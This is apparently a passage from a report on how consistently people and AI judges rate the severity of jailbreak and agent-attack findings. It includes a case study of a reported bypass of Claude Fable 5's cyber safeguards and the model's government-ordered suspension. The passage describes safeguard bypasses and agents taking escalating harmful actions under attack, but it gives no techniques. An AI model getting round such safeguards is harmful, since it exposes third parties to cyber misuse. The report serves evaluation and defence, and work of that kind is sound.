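Merging levels removes boundaries that assessors could disagree about. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators labeled changes in a language model's answers on a five-level scale. Kappa was 0.45 on the full scale (the paper also gives 0.54) and 0.68 after the researchers merged the levels into two. The annotators couldn't reliably separate partial corrections from answers that were unchanged or worse, so the researchers based their results on the two-level scale.

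Merging severity levels improves agreement only if it removes the boundary that assessors dispute. In the invented example of Marta and Joel, every disagreement was about whether a finding was critical or high, so merging all the levels below critical would leave those disagreements in place and lower kappa.

Merging severity levels also discards information. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded the worst action that AI agents took under attack on a seven-level scale. With one defense, the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of test runs that reached the top two levels rose from one to three. Three runs are too few to show that the defense made severe outcomes more common, but a yes-or-no scale would not have shown the increase at all.

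### Explicit baselines

Assessors who rate a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools need to know which tools to count. The rubric could include a dated list of these tools and specify whether the developer's own earlier models belong on it. No published study seems to have measured how much such a list improves agreement. The Frontier Model Forum thinks shared practices across the industry might help.

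Developers can also measure directly how much a model helps. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulated harmful task with and without a model, and researchers compare their success rates. Such a trial is too slow for most incoming jailbreak reports. Checking against a list of tools is faster, but somebody has to update the list and rerate old findings when the tools improve.

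### Decision trees and the SSVC pilot

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the severity score with questions that lead to a recommended action. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that CISA's version has four decision points and four priority labels. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based patching rules for federal agencies with SSVC, according to Resilient Cyber, and AIVSS has also adopted parts of the method.

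The developers of SSVC tested agreement before they released it. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts used the same information sheet to assess nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organization that uses it.

| Question | Options | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | 3 | 0.81 | 1 step |
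| How much control does it give an attacker? | 2 | 0.68 | 1 step |
| How exposed is the system? | 3 | 0.48 | 1 step |
| How valuable is the supplier's portfolio? | 2 | 0.26 | 1 step |
| How badly does it affect the organization's mission? | 5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| How badly could it affect safety? | 5 | 0.12 | 2 steps |
| Final result, as supplier | 4 | 0.23 | 1 step |
| Final result, as user | 4 | 0.30 | 2 steps |

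The analysts agreed well about whether anyone was exploiting a flaw, but barely better than chance about its effects on safety. Agreement was bound to be harder on the questions with five options, and kappa counts adjacent answers as a full disagreement. The kappas for the final result may also be too low, because CERT/CC describes treating each path through the tree as a separate label. Two analysts who reached the same priority by different paths would then count as disagreeing. When the analysts took the role of suppliers, their priorities never differed by more than one level.

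Other features of the pilot probably raised agreement. Five of the six analysts had designed SSVC, and CERT/CC calculated the statistics after the analysts had met to discuss their differences. CERT/CC then made about ten changes, including dropping the question about the supplier's portfolio, but it didn't repeat the test on the revised trees.

A decision tree also recommends how soon to fix a flaw, whereas a severity scale rates how serious the flaw is. Three of the nine flaws affected industrial control systems, and analysts most often rated the safety impact of two of these as hazardous. Suppliers were advised to fix one of the two immediately, because attackers were already exploiting it, and to leave the other for a scheduled update. This is sensible patching advice, but someone who saw only the recommendations would not know that analysts most often gave both flaws the same safety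 rating.

### Practice cases and fixed context

Practice cases work best with feedback, so that assessors learn how the rubric's owner would rate a finding and why. Clinical researchers do much more of this than most AI evaluators. For *ADAPTS* (2026), raters of psychiatric interviews trained until their ICC reached at least 0.8, then attended weekly calibration sessions to keep their standards from drifting. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

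Brief practice may not be enough to make assessors agree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators trained on one practice episode, then independently answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes. On one question they agreed only 65% of the time. When they independently answered it again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was only 0.31.

Practice ratings show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 58 conversations with educational chatbots, then revised the criteria with the lowest agreement. Exact agreement rose from 76.7% to 82.8%. Gains like this should be checked on new findings, since a revised rubric may simply fit the cases that prompted the revision.

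Assessors may still picture different situations. During informal tests of SSVC, CERT/CC found that people who disagreed about a result often disagreed about what the scenario was. Its information sheets therefore listed who used the software, how they had set it up and whether attackers were exploiting the flaw. The retailer's sheet could list the data and tools the agent can access, how many attempts the tester made, and what the clerk sees before approving an email. Marta and Joel would then not have to guess about the saved payment cards.

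Somebody has to investigate the finding before filling in the fact sheet, and an error on the sheet will mislead every assessor in the same way. If assessors have to find the facts themselves at work, their agreement there will also be lower than the agreement measured with a sheet.

### Rating before discussion

Suppose Marta and Joel rate 100 findings separately and match on 60. They discuss the other 40, and Joel changes his mind on 30, which raises their agreement to 90%. If the discussion hasn't changed how they read the rubric, they will probably match on only about 60 of the next 100. The 90% reflects how easily they can settle their differences in a meeting, and part of it may come from Joel's reluctance to argue with a senior colleague, so it can't be used to predict how consistently findings will be rated when only one of them is on duty.

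Assessors should record their ratings before discussing them and keep the originals afterward, so that agreement can be measured on independent ratings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports agreement from before its annotators resolved their differences. Discussion is still useful because it uncovers misread transcripts and gaps in the rubric.

If two assessors still disagree, a third can adjudicate. Suppose each assessor makes the right decision about holding a release 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two assessors are both right 64% of the time and split 32% of the time. If a third settles the splits with the same accuracy, the final decision is right 64% + 32% × 80% = 89.6% of the time. A three-person majority is equally accurate but takes three ratings per finding instead of an average of 2.32. The first two assessors are both wrong 4% of the time, and nobody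 reviews those decisions because the assessors agree.

This calculation requires an adjudicator who hasn't seen the earlier ratings, such as the senior clinician who rerated disputed interviews for *ADAPTS*. STAR's arbitrators lacked that independence because they read both annotators' arguments first. The adjudicator also shouldn't have a stake in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI developers contest the severity of outside testers' findings and set their own timelines for fixing them.

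### Comparing findings instead of rating them

Marta scores most findings higher than Joel does, but this makes no difference if they only have to say which of two findings is worse. In comparative judgment, assessors answer that question for many pairs, and a statistical model builds a scale from the answers. (Mell and colleagues used expert comparisons in a similar way to check the CVSS equation.) A common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each finding a weight, w:

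probability that finding A is judged worse than finding B = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

Suppose 15 assessors compare three of the retailer's findings:

| Pair | Assessors who chose the one named first | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password reset or data leak | 10 of 15 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Data leak or refund promise | 10 of 15 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| Password reset or refund promise | 12 of 15 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

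Weights of 4 for the password reset, 2 for the data leak and 1 for the refund promise fit these answers exactly. Real answers seldom fit exactly, so software calculates the weights that make those answers most likely.

Weights of 400, 200 and 100 would fit just as well, so the model ranks the findings but doesn't show whether any of them is serious enough to hold a release. To set a threshold, the retailer could add old findings with settled severity levels and place the line between two of them. A weight of 4 also doesn't mean twice as much harm as a weight of 2. If all 15 assessors thought the password reset was slightly worse than the data leak, the ratio of the two findings' weights would be infinite.

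Some evidence suggests that comparisons are more reliable than rating scales. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, showed annotators four words or phrases at a time and asked which was most positive and which was least positive. Those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs. With the same total number of annotations, the scores were more reliable than those from a rating scale. However, comparing words may be easier than comparing a leaked address with dangerous medical advice.

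*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that automated comparisons of two responses matched experts' preferences 88% of the time, against 75% for rubric scores. The experts had also compared responses, which probably favored the comparison method.

Pairwise comparisons take more work as findings accumulate. Fifty findings make 1,225 pairs, although the model needs only some of them. Comparisons also don't resolve disagreements about values. An assessor who thinks exposing an address is harmful in itself will keep ranking the leak above findings that Joel considers worse.

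### When agreement rises and validity falls

The easiest way to raise agreement is to rate only what everyone can see, such as length. In the same comparison with experts' preferences, picking the longer response matched the experts 72% of the time, nearly as often as the rubric did. Two assessors counting words would agree perfectly on which response is longer, but length doesn't make a response dangerous.

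Owiredu-Ashley faced a subtler version of this problem. The scale runs from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of harmful actions that get worse, and most levels depend on observable facts about what the agent did:

| Level | Worst action the agent completed |
| --- | --- |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user |
| L4 | Reaches another person, an outside address or shared data |
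| L5 | Gives someone access or other privileges |

Three AI judges from different companies rated 188 test runs and reached an alpha of 0.91. Half of the runs were harmless, which made many of the ratings easier. The judges also agreed on the wrong rating for every L6 chain. They all rated these chains L4 because they noticed the email to an outsider but not the escalation that followed.

A judge could apply the scale flawlessly and still misjudge severity. Permanently deleting a user's files is L3, whatever they contained, while adding an outsider to a calendar event is L4. The retailer's leak would be L4 whether the agent emailed one address or four thousand. Marta and Joel could agree on that level immediately, because it doesn't depend on anything they dispute.

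### Testing a rubric before adopting it

A team can find out how consistently people apply a rubric before it uses the ratings to hold or release a model. For a four-level rubric, a reasonable test would look like this:

| Part of the test | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Findings | 80, with about 20 at each level according to a separate panel, and many close to the release threshold |
| Raters | Ten people who will use the rubric and didn't write it, with five rating each finding |
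| Procedure | Practice cases with feedback, one information sheet per finding, no discussion, at most eight findings per sitting |
| Occasions | Each rater repeats ten findings after three months, with the sheets unchanged |
| Statistics | Exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, agreement at the release threshold, variance components, all with confidence intervals |
| Pass mark | Pairs of raters fall on the same side of the threshold at least 90% of the time; when one rates a finding above it, another does so at least 80% of the time; the interval for alpha stays above 0.667 |

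A random sample from an ordinary month would contain too few severe findings. Adding severe cases would help, but it tends to raise alpha, so the team should also recalculate the results with each severity level weighted by its usual share of findings. A total of 20 cases is also too few. When the physician matched the models on 14 of 20 facts (70%), the confidence interval ran from 48% to 86%.

The limit of eight per sitting comes from experience with CVSS. In a preliminary survey by Wunder and colleagues, experts scored ten flaws at about four minutes each, and several felt depleted afterward. The test above needs 500 ratings, including repeats, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. Findings with long transcripts would take longer.

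The pass marks are judgment calls. Before seeing any results, a team should set them based on the consequences of a wrong release decision, and decide what happens if the rubric fails. MLCommons faced such a decision when its AI evaluator's error rate was above target and it couldn't calculate margins of error that included the evaluator's mistakes. It therefore withheld each system's results for individual types of hazard (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). A retailer whose rubric failed could require two independent ratings for any finding near the release threshold until a revised version passed.

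The test also needs a check on validity. One option is to have investigators examine some of the findings in much more depth than the raters could, then compare the raters' severity ratings with the investigators' conclusions.

### What a test of the CJS draft would need

Anthropic reports no agreement test for CJS, its draft jailbreak scale, and nobody else seems to have published one. CJS is meant to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, so a test should include raters from government and outside security research as well as developers' employees. Agreement among Anthropic's staff alone would be little evidence that these groups rate jailbreaks consistently.

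With five levels instead of four, the test would need about 100 jailbreaks. Many of them should be close to the boundary between no capability gain and a slight one, since a score of 0 on that axis ends the scoring. Real examples of CJS-4 may be too rare or too sensitive to share, so the organizers might have to invent some. The draft's worked examples could serve as practice cases but not test cases, because raters may already know the answers.

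Each information sheet should include a dated list of the tools that count as available, and raters should use the same list when they repeat their ratings. The sheet should also include the jailbroken model's failures. Under the draft, capability gain is lower if only some outputs work and an attacker needs expertise to tell which. Raters who saw only the best output would therefore overrate the gain.

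Raters should record all four axis scores, the level those scores produce and the final level. Two raters could agree on every axis and still differ on the final level because only one used the discretion to raise it. If the test recorded only final levels, Anthropic couldn't tell whether to rewrite an axis or limit the discretion.

Quadratic weighting, the usual way to give partial credit for near misses, would be too generous here. On a five-level scale, it gives two raters who are one level apart 94% of the credit for an exact match, yet Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The pass mark should therefore depend on exact agreement and on agreement at whichever level triggers a response.

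## What inconsistent ratings do to deployment decisions

In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak helped take a widely used AI model offline for about 19 days. Anthropic released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, but has safeguards that block risky cyber requests. Within days, Amazon researchers got past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic.

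*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the report on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic didn't, and that evening the Commerce Department ordered it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

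Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning that it worked only in specific circumstances. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

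The government considered the jailbreak serious. White House adviser David Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

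The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording fits either a serious jailbreak that Anthropic had fixed or one that had never been serious, so the decision didn't settle who had been right. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement.

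### Evidence, baseline and acceptable risk

The two sides may not have been rating the same evidence. The order contained no specifics, and Anthropic said that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the order. Officials had Amazon's account and the calls from other companies. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this suspicion with it. If the suspicion was correct, officials had a reason to act quickly that Anthropic couldn't have taken into account.

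Anthropic and the administration also used different baselines. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken model had produced with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. The official was comparing whole models, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered because of what else might get through it. Anthropic's tests support its claim that the results in the report were ordinary, but they couldn't rule out someone taking the technique further.

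Finally, they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It planned to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Under that requirement even a trivial jailbreak is a failure, so agreeing on its severity wouldn't have ended the dispute. A shared scale such as CJS could specify which baseline to use, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

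The public evidence about what the jailbreak produced favors Anthropic. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Officials had a reasonable case for caution, though. A credible company had reported a bypass within days of release, and the model's developer had itself warned about the underlying capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But a 90-minute deadline left no time for the tests that later informed the discussion. A person close to Anthropic, cited in the Miami Herald, said the government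 had also helped test Fable 5 and approved it before release.

Severity may not have been the only factor. Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over a Pentagon contract, and Anthropic's choice of which organizations could use Mythos had strained relations further. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was a factor.

### How often scatter crosses a threshold

Nobody in the Fable 5 dispute seems to have used a numerical scale, but using one wouldn't guarantee a consistent decision. Ratings vary even when assessors have the same evidence and aren't in a dispute with each other.

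Suppose the retailer holds a release for any finding that scores 7 or more out of 10. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.27, about the same as the pooled figure for the three psychiatrists. Error then accounts for 73% of the variance:

standard error of one rating = 2 × √0.73 = 1.71 points

Now take a finding with a true score of 6, meaning that a very large number of similar assessors would give it 6 on average. An assessor has to err upward by one point, or 0.585 standard errors, to hold the release. If errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 28% of the time. Averaging several independent ratings makes it less likely:

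| Ratings averaged | Standard error | Chance that a true 6 scores 7 or more | Chance that at least one of 20 such findings does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.71 | 28% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 16% | 97% |
| 9 | 0.57 | 4% | 56% |

If any high finding blocks release, the chance of a false block grows with the number of findings. Even with nine ratings per finding, a model with 20 findings that all deserve a 6 has a 56% chance of being blocked by mistake (1 − 0.96²⁰). More thorough testing increases this risk, because a red team that reports 40 such findings instead of 20 raises the chance to about 80%.

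The same arithmetic applies to severe findings that score too low. For a finding with a true score of 8, a single rating has a 28% chance of falling below 7, and the average of nine ratings has a 4% chance. Suppose a model has three such findings, each rated once. There is only a 2% chance that all three score below 7, so at least one will probably hold the release. But if the retailer then fixes only the findings that scored 7 or more, there is a 63% chance that it releases the model with at least one severe flaw unfixed.

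Averaging helps less when raters share errors. If half of the error variance is common to all nine raters, a finding with a true severity of 6 gets an average rating of 7 or more about 22% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors are independent.

### Rules for combining ratings

When assessors disagree, the retailer needs a rule for turning their ratings into one decision. Each rule below uses independent ratings with the same standard error as before:

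| Rule | A true 6 holds the release | A true 8 doesn't hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rating | 28% | 28% |
| Highest of three | 63% | 2% |
| Majority of three | 19% | 19% |
| Average of three | 16% | 16% |
| A second rating can raise the first but not lower it | 48% | 8% |
| A second rating can lower the first but not raise it | 8% | 48% |

Deciding by the highest rating nearly eliminates missed severe findings, but it also holds the release for most findings whose true severity is 6. Adding raters makes this rule stricter instead of more accurate. With nine raters, it wrongly holds the release for a true 6 95% of the time, compared with 4% when the decision uses the average rating.

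Averaging the ratings produces slightly fewer errors than a majority vote because it uses how far each rating is from the threshold, but it is also easier to manipulate. If Marta and Joel both give a finding 6, Ruth can hold the release by giving it 9, which makes the average 7. Under majority voting, she would be outvoted whatever rating she gave.

CJS uses a version of the raise-only rule. In the table, the second opinion is an independent rating of the whole finding, which goes further than the discretion in Anthropic's draft, but the effect on errors is in the same direction. The rule produces many more false alarms but fewer missed severe findings. That trade-off makes sense for jailbreaks if a high level leads to a quick patch, but less sense if it automatically takes a model off the market.

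A developer can adopt the opposite rule unintentionally, because it looks like ordinary diligence. Suppose the retailer's product team accepts every rating that allows a release, but seeds a second opinion whenever a rating blocks one and follows that instead. This lets through 48% of the findings that deserve an 8, compared with 28% if the team always accepted the first rating. To avoid this, the retailer should decide which findings get a second rating before anyone knows the result of the first, or use a band on both sides of the threshold.

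### Safety margins and the cost of each error

The retailer can also hold releases at a score below 7, to allow for findings that scored too low. How far below depends on the cost of each error. If D is the cost of a needless delay and H is the cost of releasing a model that the retailer should have held, holding the release is cheaper on average when:

probability that the true score is 7 or more > D / (D + H)

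If the two errors cost the same, the retailer should hold the release when that probability is above 50%. If harm costs nine times as much as delay, it should hold at anything above 10%. The simplest calculation treats the true score as equally likely to be above or below the rating, and it puts the cut-off for the 10% threshold 1.28 standard errors below 7. That is 4.8 for a single rating, 5.7 for an average of three and 6.3 for an average of nine. More reliable ratings allow a narrower margin, so extra assessors can cost less than extra delays.

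That version doesn't account for how rare severe findings are. If ratings average 5, with a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.27, only about 3% of findings deserve a 7 or more. When one assessor gives a 7, the finding is most likely milder and the assessor rated it too high. The chance that it deserves at least a 7 is only about 5%. Holding the release on that rating alone is worthwhile only if the harm would be at least 19 times as bad as the delay.

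For catastrophic risks, harm could easily cost 99 times as much as delay. The cut-off for a single rating would then drop to 4.8, even though severe findings are rare. But the retailer would hold its release over more than half of all findings, so the test would be of little use. It would do better to get more ratings, or to find a response to doubtful findings that costs less than holding the release.

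CNAS suggests several such responses for the US government, from patching a jailbreak to limiting access to people with verified identities and, at the strongest, a public shutdown. A wide margin causes little disruption if the response just above the cut-off is a mild one. According to Sacks, the administration gave Anthropic a choice in June between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model.

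Delay can also cause harm. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. They lost access along with Fable 5's users, and the government restored it for some US organizations on June 26. An estimate of D should include the attacks that this loss of access might have allowed, as well as lost sales.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 have a safety margin. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that the refusals would frustrate users. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags even more harmless coding requests.

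A wider margin also produces more breaches that do no harm. Anthropic says the reported jailbreak reached only behavior inside the margin, which the classifiers had blocked as a precaution. Someone who sees only that a blocked request succeeded can't tell whether the request was inside the margin or in the dangerous category beyond it. Publishing where the margin lies would help outsiders rate such findings, but it would also show attackers which requests are worth trying. Anthropic has published a list of the kinds of requests in each category, which partly shows where the margin lies.

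Delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while a cyberattack may hurt people who have never used the model. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a narrower safety margin than the public would.

### Who gains from a high or a low rating

What assessors stand to gain can also bias their ratings. Suppose the retailer's own assessors all score findings one point too low, perhaps without realizing it. A finding with a true score of 8 would then get a 7 on average and fall below the threshold half the time. Averaging nine such ratings would leave the chance of missing it at 50%, compared with 4% for nine unbiased assessors.

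Developers usually have reasons to rate findings as less severe. Gleave points out that they grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often using rubrics outsiders can't see, and that they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Written records of a known risk could also help people sue them for negligence, which is a reason not to document a finding at all. In October 2025, Gleave's co-author Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His report may never have received a rating, so a study of how consistently developers rate findings would miss reports like it.

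People who report flaws for a bounty gain from high ratings, since many programs pay according to severity, and they can write their reports to make the findings sound worse. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, which removes the financial motive, although finding a serious flaw still helps a researcher's reputation. Outside evaluators also gain from severe findings, but they may depend on developers for access and contracts, which they could lose by rating too harshly. FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, is in this position because it tests models for many developers before release.

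Officials probably get more blame for a preventable disaster than for an unnecessary delay, so they have reason to rate findings high. A high rating can also increase their power. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 order was "a de-facto licensing regime". But officials who want their country's AI companies to succeed have a reason to rate findings low.

A rating that goes against the assessor's interests is stronger evidence than one that serves them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a report that hurt the company, which makes the report more credible. But Amazon also had a reason to report the problem, since it sells cloud services to governments and might have looked bad if it had kept a security problem quiet. Jassy also told the treasury secretary that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. His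 concern was therefore broader than one jailbreak, although the order applied to only one company.

Harsh consequences can also change what people report. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. If sharing a finding can take a product off the market within a day, a developer has good reason to rate its severity low or to put less effort into looking for more findings.

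### Who can overrule a rating

The companies' safety frameworks mostly concern how dangerous a model's capabilities are rather than how severe individual findings are. But they specify who makes the assessment and who can reject it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the group also evaluates risk levels and thresholds. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When OpenAI restructured, it also agreed to a legal requirement that its directors consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.

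OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026 and moved the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD. Such a change can alter ratings even if the written thresholds stay the same, because the new assessors may be stricter or more lenient. OpenAI could check for this by having the new assessors rate some past cases without seeing the old team's conclusions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on argument than on fixed levels. For each dangerous capability, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their models won't cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough, and in the meantime it plans to have outside experts with no stake in the outcome review its risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic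 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as letting senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, veto big advances in capability. Thezvi thinks the policy is so flexible that outsiders mainly have to trust the company.

Both companies also let competitors' actions affect how much risk they accept. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping risk acceptably low whatever others did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it means that two models with the same risk rating can get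 different deployment decisions depending on what competitors have recently released.

Letting leaders overrule an assessment isn't necessarily bad for the ratings. If a score of 7 always blocks release, anyone who wants to release the model has to argue for a score below 7. If a named executive can release it anyway by explaining why in writing, the 7 can stay on the record. Gleave recommends something similar for jailbreak reports. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overrode the expert's rating would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the override in published statistics. The public could then see if a developer regularly rated findings too low.

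### How much discussion corrects

An obvious objection to the arithmetic is that nobody decides to release a model based on a number alone. A high rating prompts people to rerun the attack, question the assessor and consider what else might limit the harm. On this view, variation in the initial ratings matters much less than it seems, because careful people correct it before it affects anything important.

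Discussion can catch many false alarms. Suppose each finding gets one rating, and discussion catches 80% of the findings that wrongly score 7 or more. The chance that a finding with a true severity of 6 blocks release then drops from 28% to about 6%. With 20 such findings, the chance of at least one false block is still about 68%. If each finding gets nine ratings before the discussion, that chance falls to about 15%. Discussion and reliable ratings therefore prevent more false blocks together than either does alone.

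The Fable 5 dispute took weeks of discussion to resolve. Hours of calls on June 12 produced no agreement, and meetings in Washington the following week ended in an impasse. The controls were lifted after more than two weeks of joint review, testing and work on a new classifier. Discussion seems to have worked once both sides had evidence to examine together, but by then the model had been offline for most of the month.

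Discussion is much less likely to correct the rating of a severe finding that scores too low, because people rarely meet to discuss a finding that someone has rated 5. When there are more reports than anyone can discuss, as with the tens of thousands of possible flaws that Claude has flagged in open-source software, the initial rating largely determines which ones get attention.

The retailer could lower the score at which discussion starts without changing the score at which it holds a release. If it discusses only findings that score 7 or more on a single rating, it misses 28% of those that deserve an 8. Lowering the cutoff to 5 reduces that to 4%, but with an average score of 5, the retailer would have to discuss half of all findings instead of about 16%.
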